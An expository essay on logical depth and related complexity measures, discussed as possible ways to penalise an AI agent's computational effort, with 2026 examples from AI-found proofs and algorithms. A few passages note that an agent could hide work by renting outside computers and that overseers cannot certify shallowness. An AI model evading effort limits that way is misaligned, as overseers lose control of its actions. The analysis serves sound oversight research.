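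### Long histories with shallow results

The old rock mentioned earlier has the reverse problem. Uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, and the proportion that has decayed into lead shows a rock's age. Given the age, a program can calculate the expected proportion from a single formula and use stored coin tosses to decide which atoms have decayed, without simulating the years one by one. So although the rock is billions of years old, it is shallow if nothing more complicated happened to it.

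A complicated history can also leave a shallow result if the evidence of it disappears. Bennett's example is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that a fixed rule updates at every step. It starts from a regular pattern with one defect, and its depth at first increases with the number of steps. Suppose its state takes 100,000 bits to write down. After a billion steps, a program can reproduce that state from the rule, the starting pattern and the number of steps. That number takes only 30 bits to write down, so this program is much shorter than the print program.

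The rule is reversible, so the system eventually returns to its starting pattern, which may take on the order of 2^(100,000) steps. At a typical moment in this cycle, the number of steps so far takes about 100,000 bits to write down. A program that replays the history must contain this number, so it is no shorter than one that simply prints the state. Bennett concludes that the actual history is then no more plausible than verbatim copying, so the state is shallow again even after a vast computation.

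The physicists Seth Lloyd and Heinz Pagels proposed a measure, thermodynamic depth, that depends on an object's actual history. Asked about it after a lecture, Bennett said that, as he understood it, an igneous rock would have a large thermodynamic depth because its history involved a lot of dissipation, although its logical depth is small. Two identical ephemerides, one calculated and the other copied, have the same logical depth but may differ in thermodynamic depth. The designer of a thinking penalty wants to measure the work actually done, and a measure of this kind comes closer to that. But it can't be determined from the object alone. It requires a record of the process, and an agent that rents a computer elsewhere can keep the work it does there out of that record.

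### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. They proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can develop a singularity in three dimensions, meaning that a fluid that starts at rest and is driven only by a smooth force can reach unbounded speeds in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. Solving the problem took 2.7 million messages and approximately 130 billion output tokens, and the agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

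Ten thousand agents running for the whole 88 hours would do 880,000 hours of work, about a century for a single agent. Depth might reflect either the 88 hours or the 880,000, since Bennett allows for both a parallel reference machine and a serial one, which would have to do the agents' work one step at a time.

These figures come from OpenAI's records of the process, and a reader could not recover any of them from the proof. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verifying it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that this check gives mathematicians confidence in the result. But the check would have given the same result however much work had gone into producing the proof.

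Most of what the agents wrote can't be in the proof. Even a proof of 1.3 million tokens, enough to fill several thick books, would contain only one token for every 100,000 they generated. The proof may still be evidence of much more of the work, because finding it may have required many failed attempts. That depends on whether a short program could have produced the proof without them.

The search could easily have avoided some of its work. OpenAI asked separate groups of agents to prove that solutions always stay smooth and to prove that they can break down. The finished proof shows that they can break down. It leaves the smoothness question open, because the official smoothness statements assume that no outside force acts on the fluid. A program written to look only for a breakdown skips the work on smoothness. At worst, a longer search could have discovered that choice, so the program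 is compressible by one bit and still counts as economical at any significance level above one. The proof is therefore evidence of the effort spent on smoothness only at the confidence of a single coin toss, apart from any ideas that the smoothness agents passed on to the others.

The same reasoning applies to dead ends in the search for a breakdown. A hint that selects the right one of 1,024 approaches takes ten bits. Bennett's estimate of the overhead suggests that a robust claim of depth needs a significance level of a few thousand bits. At 3,000 bits, an economical program could contain almost 300 such hints. The proof's depth at that level could include only the work that a prover with all those hints would still have to do.

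Nobody knows how much work that is. A very short program could find some proof by trying every possible text in order until Lean accepted one. It would take extremely long to run and would need further information to select OpenAI's proof from all the valid ones. Its long running time doesn't make the proof deep, because a faster program might also be economical. Bennett observes that proving a lower bound on depth is harder than proving an upper bound, because it requires showing that no equally simple cause could have produced the same effect faster. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) suggests that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had at the time, would be harder to construct than a random string. This is a plausible intuition about difficult proofs, but it doesn't establish the depth of any particular proof.

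The Navier–Stokes proof may also be evidence of work that the 130 billion tokens don't include. The agents used a model that had already been trained extensively, and they could read a stored copy of the internet. They also received a solution to a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 other agents had found that solution in about 50 hours. All of this belongs to the starting depth. If the proof is very deep, much of that depth may come from earlier mathematics and the model's training.

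The origin of some of this earlier work became disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on related problems with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's account of asking whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions with OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but can't rule this out. The proof's text, and therefore its depth, would be the same whether or not that data helped.

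Sunehag mentions a paper, posted the day after the Navier–Stokes proof was announced, that used a language model to inspect the Lean version and prove a further result from it. If the Navier–Stokes proof is deep, a paper that incorporates it will also be deep, even if the new part took only a day. Unless we subtract the depth of the original proof, we would count the 10,000 agents' work as part of that day's work.

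## Do sophistication and effective complexity measure work too?

Logical depth measures how long an object takes to compute. Two related quantities, sophistication and effective complexity, measure how many bits it takes to state an object's regularities. Like depth, both are low for a run of zeros and for a list of coin tosses. Theorems tie them closely to depth, so in a sense they do measure work, but only in amounts too large for any physical computer to carry out.

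### Two-part descriptions

Suppose someone tosses a coin 500,000 times and writes each result down twice, which gives a string x of a million bits. The shortest program for x has a little over 500,000 bits. Such a program can be organized in two parts. The first specifies a finite set A that contains x, here the set of all million-bit strings whose bits come in equal pairs. The second gives the position of x in an alphabetical list of A. The set has 2^(500,000) members, so the position takes 500,000 bits, while the rule about pairs takes perhaps 100.

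Other sets would also do. The set of all million-bit strings is even easier to specify, but the position of x in it takes a million bits, so the whole description is about twice as long as it needs to be. The set that contains only x requires no position at all, but specifying it takes over 500,000 bits and mixes the coin tosses in with the rule. In the 1970s, Kolmogorov proposed looking for the simplest set whose two-part description is about as short as the shortest program. The complexity of that set is the sophistication of x:

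soph_s(x) = min { K(A) : x is in A, and K(A) + log₂|A| ≤ K(x) + s }

Here K(A) is the length of the shortest program that prints every member of A and halts, and |A| is the number of members. The significance level s is the number of bits by which the two-part description may be longer than the shortest program. The string of doubled tosses has a sophistication of about 100 bits.

The name "sophistication" comes from Moshe Koppel, whose version used functions instead of sets (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013, *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*). In its modern form, the first part is a program p, the second part is an input d, and p turns d into x. The program must halt on every input. Without this condition, p could be a short interpreter and d the shortest program for x, so every string would have a tiny sophistication. An interpreter fails the condition because some of the programs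 it might receive never halt. For a string of n bits, the set and function versions agree to within a multiple of log n, both in their values and in the significance level.

### Effective complexity

Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd used a probability distribution in place of the set. Ay, Müller and Szkoła, who made the proposal precise in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, compare the task to that of a scientist who has some data x and wants a theory of the process behind it. The theory is a distribution E over strings. It should be simple, so K(E) should be small. It should also leave little to chance, so its entropy H(E), roughly the average number of bits needed to specify an outcome once E is known, should be small too. A theory is good if it meets two conditions:

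E(x) ≥ 2^(−H(E)(1 + δ)) and K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ

The first condition requires x to be about as probable as a typical outcome of E, with δ as the tolerance. The second requires the theory and its leftover randomness together to take at most Δ bits more than the shortest program for x. The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among the good theories.

A million tosses of a biased coin that lands heads 11% of the time have an entropy of about 500,000 bits, so a typical run has a probability of around 2^(−500,000). The theory takes perhaps 100 bits to state, so the effective complexity of a typical run is about 100 bits or less. A run of a million tails is more probable under this theory than a typical run, so it meets the first condition. It fails the second because a program of under 100 bits can produce it, while the theory's length plus its entropy is over 500,000 bits.

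The table shows how both measures treat three strings of a million bits each. For effective complexity, the members of each set are equally likely outcomes. The figures are rough.

| String | Simplest good set | Bits to specify the set | Bits to pick out the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | that string alone | under 100 | 0 |
| Coin tosses, each written twice | all strings of paired bits | about 100 | 500,000 |
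| Coin tosses | all strings of a million bits | under 100 | 1,000,000 |

The Kolmogorov complexity of these strings ranges from under 100 bits to about a million, but their sophistication and effective complexity are low for all of them. Ay, Müller and Szkoła prove that the effective complexity of an incompressible string of n bits is at most log₂ n plus a term of order log log n. When n is a million, log₂ n is about 20 bits.

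Neither measure can be much larger than K(x), because the set or distribution containing only x can always serve as the model of x. The million binary digits of π that start at the trillionth have a program of under 1,000 bits. Their sophistication is therefore under about 1,000 bits, although computing them probably takes more than a trillion steps. The same applies to Bennett's diagonal string, which has a proven depth of over a trillion steps.

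Highly sophisticated strings exist. Ay, Müller and Szkoła show that for every length n, some string has an effective complexity close to n. But it is very hard to prove that any particular string is highly sophisticated. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, using a theorem of Chaitin's. Every formal system has a limit L, often no more than a few thousand bits, such that it cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x. A string with high sophistication must also have high Kolmogorov complexity, so essentially the same limit applies to proofs of sophistication.

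### The busy beaver scale

Sophistication is a number of bits and depth is a number of steps, so comparing them requires a conversion. Antunes and colleagues replace a running time t with the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long before halting:

bb(t) = min { |q| : q halts after t or more steps }

This is an inverse of the busy beaver function, so it grows extremely slowly. Write bbdepth_s(x) for the depth of x after this conversion, using the near-shortest version of depth. Antunes and colleagues prove that for some constant e and all sufficiently long strings x of n bits:

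bbdepth at level s + e·log n ≤ soph_s(x) + e·log n

soph at level s + e·log n ≤ bbdepth_s(x) + e·log n

So the two measures are equal up to a logarithmic error, which affects both the values and the significance levels at which they match.

The first inequality holds because a program that always halts has a longest running time over all inputs of a given length. Suppose p is a 5,000-bit program that always halts and turns a 400,000-bit input into x. A second program can contain p, run it on every 400,000-bit input, and then run for at least as long as the slowest of those runs, and so for at least as long as p takes to produce x. The second program needs only p and the number 400,000, so it is barely longer than 5,000 bits. The depth of x on the busy beaver scale is therefore at most slightly more than 5,000.

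For the second inequality, suppose x has a near-shortest program of 405,000 bits that halts before the slowest halting program of 5,000 bits. We run all programs of these two lengths in parallel, list the outputs of the 405,000-bit programs in the order the programs finish, and draw a line across the list whenever a 5,000-bit program halts. Since x appears before the last line, it belongs to a finished block. There are at most 2^(5,000) lines, so the number of the line that ends the block takes at most 5,000 bits. That number is enough to reconstruct the block, so the block is a set that contains x and has a complexity of little more than 5,000 bits.

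This set also gives a short enough two-part description. If the block has 2ᵐ members, the list contains at most 2^(405,000 − m) blocks of that size or larger. Specifying the right block takes 405,000 − m bits, and specifying the position of x within it takes another m. The total is 405,000 bits, the length of the program we started from, plus a few logarithmic terms for the lengths and the size of the block.

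The logarithmic error can't be reduced to a constant. Antunes and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that if the significance levels differ only by a constant, then for infinitely many strings, sophistication exceeds depth on the busy beaver scale by an amount proportional to the string's length.

### The threshold for effective complexity

Ay, Müller and Szkoła had already found a link between effective complexity and depth. Let C(x) be the length of the shortest program for x when programs don't have to mark their own ends, and let f be any increasing computable function. Their theorem applies to what they call well-behaved strings, for which K(x) is at least C(x) + K(C(x)) minus a constant. Most strings satisfy this if the constant is large enough. For such a string:

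if the effective complexity of x exceeds K(C(x)) + K(s) + K(f) + ω, then depth_s(x) > f(C(x))

The constant ω depends only on the machine, and the theorem sets the allowance Δ to s + K(s) + K(f) plus a constant. For a million-bit string, K(C(x)) is at most about 30 bits plus a constant, because C(x) is a number of at most about a million. The function f can grow extremely fast and still have a short description. Ay, Müller and Szkoła suggest a tower of exponents, n^(n^(n^...)), with n levels. With this choice of f, a string slightly above the threshold must have a depth greater than the value of such a tower.

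To see why, suppose x did have a near-shortest program that finished within the time set by f. Then x would be in the set of outputs of all programs of up to C(x) + s bits that finish within that time. Anyone who knows f and the number C(x) + s can compute this set by running every program of up to that length and stopping each at the deadline. The set has fewer than 2^(C(x) + s + 1) members, so the theory that makes them all equally likely has a total close to K(x) and is a good theory of x. This theory is also very simple, so the effective complexity of x would be below the threshold.

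Below the threshold, depth can be as small as possible. Strings of coin tosses have an effective complexity just under it, and their depth is about their length. Ay, Müller and Szkoła compare the sudden change at the threshold to a phase transition, such as the freezing of water. Some strings below the threshold are still deep. The digits of π take a trillion steps to compute, but they are below it because a trillion is far less than a tower of exponents hundreds of levels high.

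### A second's work and a century's

On the busy beaver scale, all feasible amounts of computing look the same. A computer that performs a billion steps per second performs about 2³⁰ steps in one second and about 2⁶² in a century. A program that runs for 2ᵐ steps needs only a short counting loop and the number m. Writing 30 takes five bits, and writing 62 takes six. A century of computing therefore measures about one bit more than a second of it, while the error in the theorem is a multiple of 20 bits for a million-bit string. Even a program that runs for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, which no physical computer could complete, needs only about 20 bits for its exponent.

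The slow growth law extends this to anything an agent could produce in a feasible time from a shallow start. The output's depth on the busy beaver scale is almost certainly a small number of bits, and its sophistication is then at most logarithmic in its length, by the theorem of Antunes and colleagues. This is true whether the agent took the first acceptable plan or spent a century searching for a better one, so a penalty on sophistication or effective complexity would not discourage searching.

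Finzi and colleagues make a similar complaint about physical systems. When two fluids mix, they form complicated patterns, but an observer with unlimited computing power could reproduce them from simple laws and some random starting data. The patterns therefore have low sophistication, and they are complicated only for an observer who can't run the simulation.

The coarse scale has the advantage that it hardly depends on the choice of machine. Antunes and colleagues show that changing the machine shifts depth by at most a constant, as long as the original machine takes at least one step per bit of output. But a scale too coarse to reflect differences in speed between machines also can't distinguish a second of computation from a century of it.

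This scale also doesn't add up work. Bédard (2020) proves in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* that the depth of a pair of strings x and y on this scale is about the larger of the depth of x and the depth of y relative to x. Ordinary running times add, but the sum of two busy beaver times of different sizes is roughly the larger one. An agent that did two equally long, unrelated calculations would therefore score about the same as an agent that did one.

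### What the values depend on

Sophistication uses finite sets to describe regularities and chooses among them by the length of the two-part description. Critics often object that these choices seem arbitrary, but Bédard replies that other choices give essentially the same result. Computable probability distributions work as well as finite sets. Instead of minimizing description length, one can look for the smallest set of a given complexity, or for the set in which x is most typical. Nikolay Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi proved that all three principles lead to the same curve to within logarithmic terms.

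The choice of significance level is a more serious problem. Luís Antunes and colleagues prove that for some constant e and every large s, there are infinitely many strings whose sophistication falls by at least three quarters of their length when the level rises from s to s + e·log s. A million-bit string of this kind would lose at least 750,000 bits of sophistication when s rose from 1,000 to about 1,000 + 10e. Antunes and Lance Fortnow had proposed a more stable version, coarse sophistication, which adds the significance level to the score as a penalty. Critics replied that a slight change in the penalty's weight can still change the result drastically. Antunes and colleagues conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of the significance level and can't be summarized by a single number, which is also true of depth.

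Effective complexity depends on its allowance Δ in a similar way. For a million-bit string with a Kolmogorov complexity of 900,000 bits, the theory that all million-bit strings are equally likely has a total of slightly over a million bits. Once Δ exceeds about 100,000 bits, that counts as a good theory, and the string's effective complexity drops to around 20 bits plus smaller terms, however much structure the string has.

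Effective complexity can also depend on which features of the data the observer thinks need explaining. Ay, Müller and Szkoła let an observer restrict which theories are considered. For example, a physicist who insists that a theory of the universe account for the value of the fine-structure constant, about 1/137, will tend to find a higher effective complexity than a colleague who regards the value as an accident. The two can disagree without either making a mistake. Ay, Müller and Szkoła consider such restrictions useful because scientists often know something about a process besides the data, such as the temperature of a gas. The link to depth still holds if a program can check whether a string satisfies the restriction and if mixtures of permitted theories are also permitted, but the threshold rises by the number of bits needed to state the restriction.

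The simplest good set may also have little to do with any recognizable regularities in x. The proof above gives an example, a block of strings whose programs happened to finish between the same two events. Antunes and colleagues describe a proposed repair that requires a short program that halts on every input and computes the set from x. They report that this version can be much larger than ordinary sophistication, and that strings with high values can appear with non-negligible probability in some statistical experiments. The repaired measure therefore no longer matches depth.

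Sophistication and depth also fail to match when an observer receives extra information, as in relative depth. Bédard shows that they then differ even on the busy beaver scale, and that the size of the difference depends on how the extra information helps to solve the halting problem.

### Epiplexity

A measure that reflects feasible computation has to count running time on an ordinary scale. *Measuring Static Complexity* (Goertzel, 1992) adds it to the length of the description. A program y with input z is a pattern in x only if a|y| + b|z| + ct is less than |x|, where t is the number of steps and a, b and c are weights. With all weights equal to 1, a formula for π is not a pattern in the million digits that start at the trillionth, because computing them takes over a trillion steps. If c is one billionth, a trillion steps add only 1,000 bits and the formula may qualify. Nothing in the theory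 determines how many bits each step should add.

Another approach is to give the observer a fixed time limit, but Finzi and colleagues show that simply adding one to sophistication doesn't work. Suppose we compare the two-part description with the shortest program that produces x within the limit. The first part can then be an interpreter that runs any program it receives and stops it when time runs out, and the second part can be the whole program for x. The interpreter always halts, so it satisfies Koppel's condition. The sophistication of every string is then at most the length of the interpreter, once the significance level is large enough to cover that length.

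Finzi and colleagues therefore define their measure, epiplexity, for a random source of data X instead of a single string. They consider programs P that describe a probability distribution and can, within T steps, both draw a sample and calculate the probability of any given string. The best program, P*, minimizes the expected length of a two-part description:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here E is the average over the data X may produce. The epiplexity S_T(X) is |P*|, the length of the best program. The remaining part, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), which measures how unpredictable the data still are to an observer with this time limit.

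Pseudorandom generators show how epiplexity differs from Kolmogorov complexity. If a generator stretches a short secret key into a million bits, the output has low Kolmogorov complexity, because the key and the generator determine it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is cryptographically secure, its output has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity for an observer limited to polynomial time, just like coin tosses. Sources with high epiplexity are harder to construct. Assuming that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, they prove only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length.

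Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A network with N parameters takes about 6ND arithmetic operations to train on D tokens, plus 2N for each token of the data it is then used to describe. Counting the bits in the network's weights would greatly exaggerate what it has learned, so they measure the information it absorbs during training. The simpler of their two methods takes the network's loss on each new piece of training data, subtracts the finished network's loss on that piece, and adds up the differences. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 8 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the estimate is 2.5 million bits. On random data the loss never falls, and on very simple data it falls almost at once, so both give low estimates.

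This method relies on a heuristic argument to separate what the network has learned from noise in the data. A more rigorous method trains a second network, the student, on samples from the first, the teacher. The number of bits needed to transmit each sample depends on how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's, and the sum over all steps is the length of an explicit code for the trained student. The second method takes two to ten times as long to run as the first and typically gives estimates several times smaller. For either method, Finzi and colleagues search for the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total description within the time limit.

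### Equal work, unequal epiplexity

In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to compare sources that require the same amount of computation. They took rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained networks to predict the final row from the first. For each of three rules, they estimated the epiplexity of 100 million tokens of final rows. Rule 15 gave low entropy and low epiplexity, rule 30 gave maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity, and rule 54 gave moderate entropy and high epiplexity.

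All three rules take the same 48 updates and have equally short programs. Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left neighbor, so after 48 steps the pattern has only moved 48 places to the right, which a network learns quickly. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks learn nothing useful. Rule 54 produces moving structures that collide in regular ways, and a network can keep improving its predictions by learning more about them. Epiplexity therefore measures the structure an observer can learn from the data, not the work that went into producing the data.

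Giving the observer more computing power can also make epiplexity fall, even though the work that produced the data stays the same. In a second experiment, with 64 updates of rule 54, some networks predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows. At first, more computing power let the direct networks learn more of the moving structures, and epiplexity rose. Beyond a certain budget, networks that wrote out a row after every fourth update gave a shorter total description, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly.

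Epiplexity also depends on the order of the data. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games that put either the moves or the final position first. With larger computing budgets, the same games had higher epiplexity when the final position came first. Working out the final position from the moves is routine, whereas predicting the moves from the final position requires a better understanding of the board. Networks trained with the final position first were also better, after further training, at judging which player was ahead.

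Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity to help choose training data, and their results for natural data suggest that it may be useful for this. They compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images, with a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest, and over 99% of the information in the images was random. For larger datasets, they derive a formula from published scaling laws, which describe how a network's loss falls as its size and training data increase. With unlimited computing power, the formula gives about 90 billion bits for a trillion tokens of text and about 1.3 billion for a trillion tokens of images measuring 8 by 8 pixels. These figures come from the simpler method, so they are probably too high.

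The total description length, S_T + H_T, is more informative about work than epiplexity alone. It never increases as the time limit T rises, because an observer with more time can still use every program that finishes within a shorter limit. The graph of the total against T is essentially the curve Kolmogorov proposed studying. For the digits of π, the total drops sharply when T reaches about their logical depth.

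## Can depth be computed or estimated?

No program can compute the depth of every string, even at a fixed significance level such as 1,000 bits. If such a program existed, another program could apply it to all 2ⁿ strings of n bits and record the largest depth, T(n). Bennett's diagonal procedure could then use T(n) as its time limit and output an n-bit string deeper than T(n). A short program computes this limit from n, so the limit takes few bits to state, and for large n the significance of the result is far above 1,000 bits. This contradicts the definition of T(n) as the largest depth of any n-bit string.

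Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. At a conference, a listener objected that it must be undefined, since nobody can know whether a random program will ever stop. Bennett replied that it is uncomputable but still well defined. A string has a definite depth, and the practical question is how much we can learn about it.

### Proving that an object is deep or shallow

Suppose someone wants to prove that a string x is more than a billion steps deep at a significance level of 1,000 bits. The reference machine can read at most about a billion bits of program in a billion steps, so only finitely many programs could produce x that fast. The prover runs each of these programs for a billion steps and lists those that output x. For every program on the list, the prover must then find a description at least 1,000 bits shorter than the program, by running all possible programs side by side and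 comparing their outputs with the list. If x is that deep, all these descriptions exist and the search will eventually find them. However, the prover may have to try about 2 to the power of a billion programs, so the proof is possible only in principle.

If x is not that deep, at least one program on the list cannot be compressed by 1,000 bits, and the search never ends. The prover never learns this, because a shorter description might still be found. At any moment, the best estimate of the depth is the shortest running time among the programs that nobody has yet compressed by 1,000 bits. This estimate can rise but never fall, and in general nobody can tell when it has reached its final value. Bennett considers it a necessary feature of science that some phenomena are always incompletely understood and seem more random and less deep than they are.

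To prove that x is shallow, one must show that some fast program for it can't be compressed by 1,000 bits. Chaitin's theorem limits proofs of shallowness, as it does proofs of high sophistication. If a formal system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above 5,000 bits, it can't prove that a program of 6,000 bits or more can't be compressed by 1,000 bits. A program that contains 750 characters of plain text and prints them is already that long.

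Very simple objects are an exception. A program of under 1,000 bits can't be compressible by 1,000 bits, so finding a fast program that short proves that its output is shallow at that level. The loop that writes a million zeros is one example. No such program exists for a million coin tosses, but someone who watched the coins land can be almost certain that the string is shallow, because fewer than one string in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is compressible by 1,000 bits. That confidence depends on knowing how the string arose, since someone given only the string can't rule out that a short program produced it after running for a very long time.

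To enforce a limit on an agent's effort, an overseer needs evidence that its output is shallow. If the limit is 100 billion steps, the overseer could in principle prove that an output is deeper than that, but in general could not prove that it is within the limit. Bennett says uncomputability is no obstacle to his theoretical work because he assumes a known cause, such as a physical system's initial conditions and equations of motion, and proves theorems about its typical effects. For an agent, the cause would be its code, its data and the number of steps it ran. An overseer who knew all this could put an upper bound on the output's depth, but would already know the effort that depth was supposed to measure.

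### The elliptic-curve seeds

The origin of an object can be hard to find even if the object was quick to make. Such objects are called cryptic. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator is an extreme case for anyone who doesn't have the key.

A less extreme case involves the elliptic curves in a digital signature standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted in 2000. Each curve came with a seed, a 160-bit string that is hashed to determine part of the curve's equation. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explanation. The hash function kept the agency from choosing a curve and working backwards to a seed, but the agency could still have tried enormous numbers of seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. The suspicion was therefore of hidden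 search, which a thinking penalty is also meant to discourage, and the seeds looked random whether or not the agency had searched.

According to the best-known story, Jerry Solinas, an employee of the agency, hashed a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and later forgot the exact words. In October 2026, a team at Anthropic using its model Claude found that the story was wrong. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes the actual method, which Valsorda reimplemented to check it. Someone started drand48, an ordinary random number generator, from the computer's clock and drew one byte at a time. Each run of 20 bytes formed a candidate seed, which a test rejected if the resulting curve was unsuitable. The seed of the curve P-256 is the 1,842nd candidate from a generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997.

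Given the generator, the seed can be described in far fewer than 160 bits. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, so the starting time takes 26 bits, and the number 1,842 takes another 11. A program with these 37 bits draws 36,840 bytes and prints the last 20, which takes a modern computer a tiny fraction of a second. Finding the seed originally took longer, because somebody had to test the candidate curves, and Valsorda notes that such calculations were state of the art in 1997. A program could repeat those tests and take the second candidate to pass, since P-256 came from the second suitable seed in that run. Specifying the seed this way saves only about ten bits compared with stating the number 1,842. The seed is therefore evidence of the testing only at a significance level of about ten bits, or odds of one in a thousand.

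The discovery puts an upper limit on how much choice the agency had. Valsorda supposes that it could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates for each second. That gives about 30 bits of freedom, or a billion possible seeds. This rules out an attack described by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, which would exploit a hypothetical class of weak curves but requires 70 bits of freedom, or about a trillion times as many seeds. The standard includes only about half the candidates that pass the known tests, and Valsorda found no good reason for the omissions.

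Once someone had guessed the generator, they had to check about 500 billion seeds (8,000 for every second of the two years), which is a modest job for a modern computer. Before that guess, a person estimating the information in the seeds would have had to treat all 160 bits as random.

### When a shortcut turns up

Most estimates of depth, like the one for the digits of π, also depend on the belief that no shortcut exists. Complexity theorists have studied such beliefs more carefully, and two of the best known turned out to be false in October 2026.

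The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. A textbook algorithm solves it in time proportional to n², and the 3SUM hypothesis held that no algorithm could lower the exponent. A second hypothesis made the same claim about all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network, where the exponent for n points was 3. Claude discovered an algorithm that refutes both hypotheses, and *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and extends it. The exponents fall to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths.

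The evidence for the old exponents had been mostly that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes notes the computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote two years earlier, in which he gave this as the main reason people believed in the exponents. He already said then that it was not mathematical evidence. He also regretted the lack of a theorem like the one for satisfiability, which shows that a fast algorithm for that problem would give fast algorithms for a huge class of others. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had also tried approaches similar to the successful one, using different algebraic identities, and failed.

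Researchers had proved the old exponents necessary only for restricted kinds of algorithm. For example, any fixed sequence of additions and minimum operations needs about n³ of them to find all the shortest paths. The new algorithm avoids this bound by converting the problem into counting triangles in a network without distances, which it does by multiplying matrices. It saves time by skipping operations that affect only entries of the product it doesn't need. Researchers originally developed this conversion to show that the triangle problem was hard, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that it also provides a way to solve the original problem once the triangle problem turns out to be easier.

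Logical depth is defined over all programs for a universal computer, so a lower bound that holds only for restricted algorithms doesn't show that an output is deep. The hypotheses wouldn't have shown this even if they had been true, because they concerned the hardest inputs of each size. The depth of a particular table of distances depends on how fast a program close to the shortest possible can produce that table.

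Ignoring constant factors, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 cuts the work by only about 1% for a list of a million numbers, and halves it only for a list of about 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers. But the new exponents may not be final. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, November 2026) gives a different algorithm for 3SUM that also beats n². The same approach disproved the corresponding hypothesis for finding k numbers that add up to zero, for every odd k. Gasarch suggests conjecturing instead that 3SUM can't be solved with an exponent below 1.5, though he jokes that an AI will eventually disprove that too.

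A third belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was overturned in the same month. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. Under the hypothesis, worst-case time grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm that also counts the solutions. OpenAI found a 2^(o(n)) algorithm too, and Computational Complexity gives its running time as 2 to the power of a multiple of n·log log n/√(log n). This algorithm also saves little at realistic sizes. If the multiple is 1, the exponent falls to n/2 only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶.

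### Fixing a time limit

A computer can finish a search for short programs if there is a limit on how long each program may run. Let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. Luís Antunes, Lance Fortnow, Dieter van Melkebeek and N. V. Vinodchandran proposed the difference

Kᵗ(x) − K(x)

as a measure they called computational depth. It takes a time limit and returns a number of bits, which, as Vereshchagin and Shen note, reverses the near-shortest version of logical depth.

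With a limit of 30 billion steps, the difference is about zero for the earlier million-bit strings of zeros and coin tosses, because their shortest programs finish well within the limit. For the digits of π from the trillionth on, it is about 999,000 bits if there is no shortcut, because only a program that stores the digits is fast enough. For the 25,000 puzzle answers, it is about 500,000 bits if each test of a candidate takes one step, because a program must store about 20 bits of every answer to finish in time.

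This is close to what an effort limit requires. The difference exceeds s bits exactly when every program within s bits of the shortest takes more than t steps. It therefore shows whether x is deeper than the limit, and with what confidence, but not by how much. At a limit of 30 billion steps, digits of π that take a trillion steps to reach have nearly the same computational depth as digits that take a quadrillion.

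Kᵗ(x) is computable, because one can run every program up to the length of the print program for t steps each. For a million-bit string, this isn't feasible, because there are about 2^(1,000,000) such programs. K(x) isn't computable. Finding a short program for x proves that K(x) is at most that program's length, so the computational depth, Kᵗ(x) − K(x), is at least Kᵗ(x) minus that length. Failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists, so computational depth also can't be used to certify that an output is shallow.

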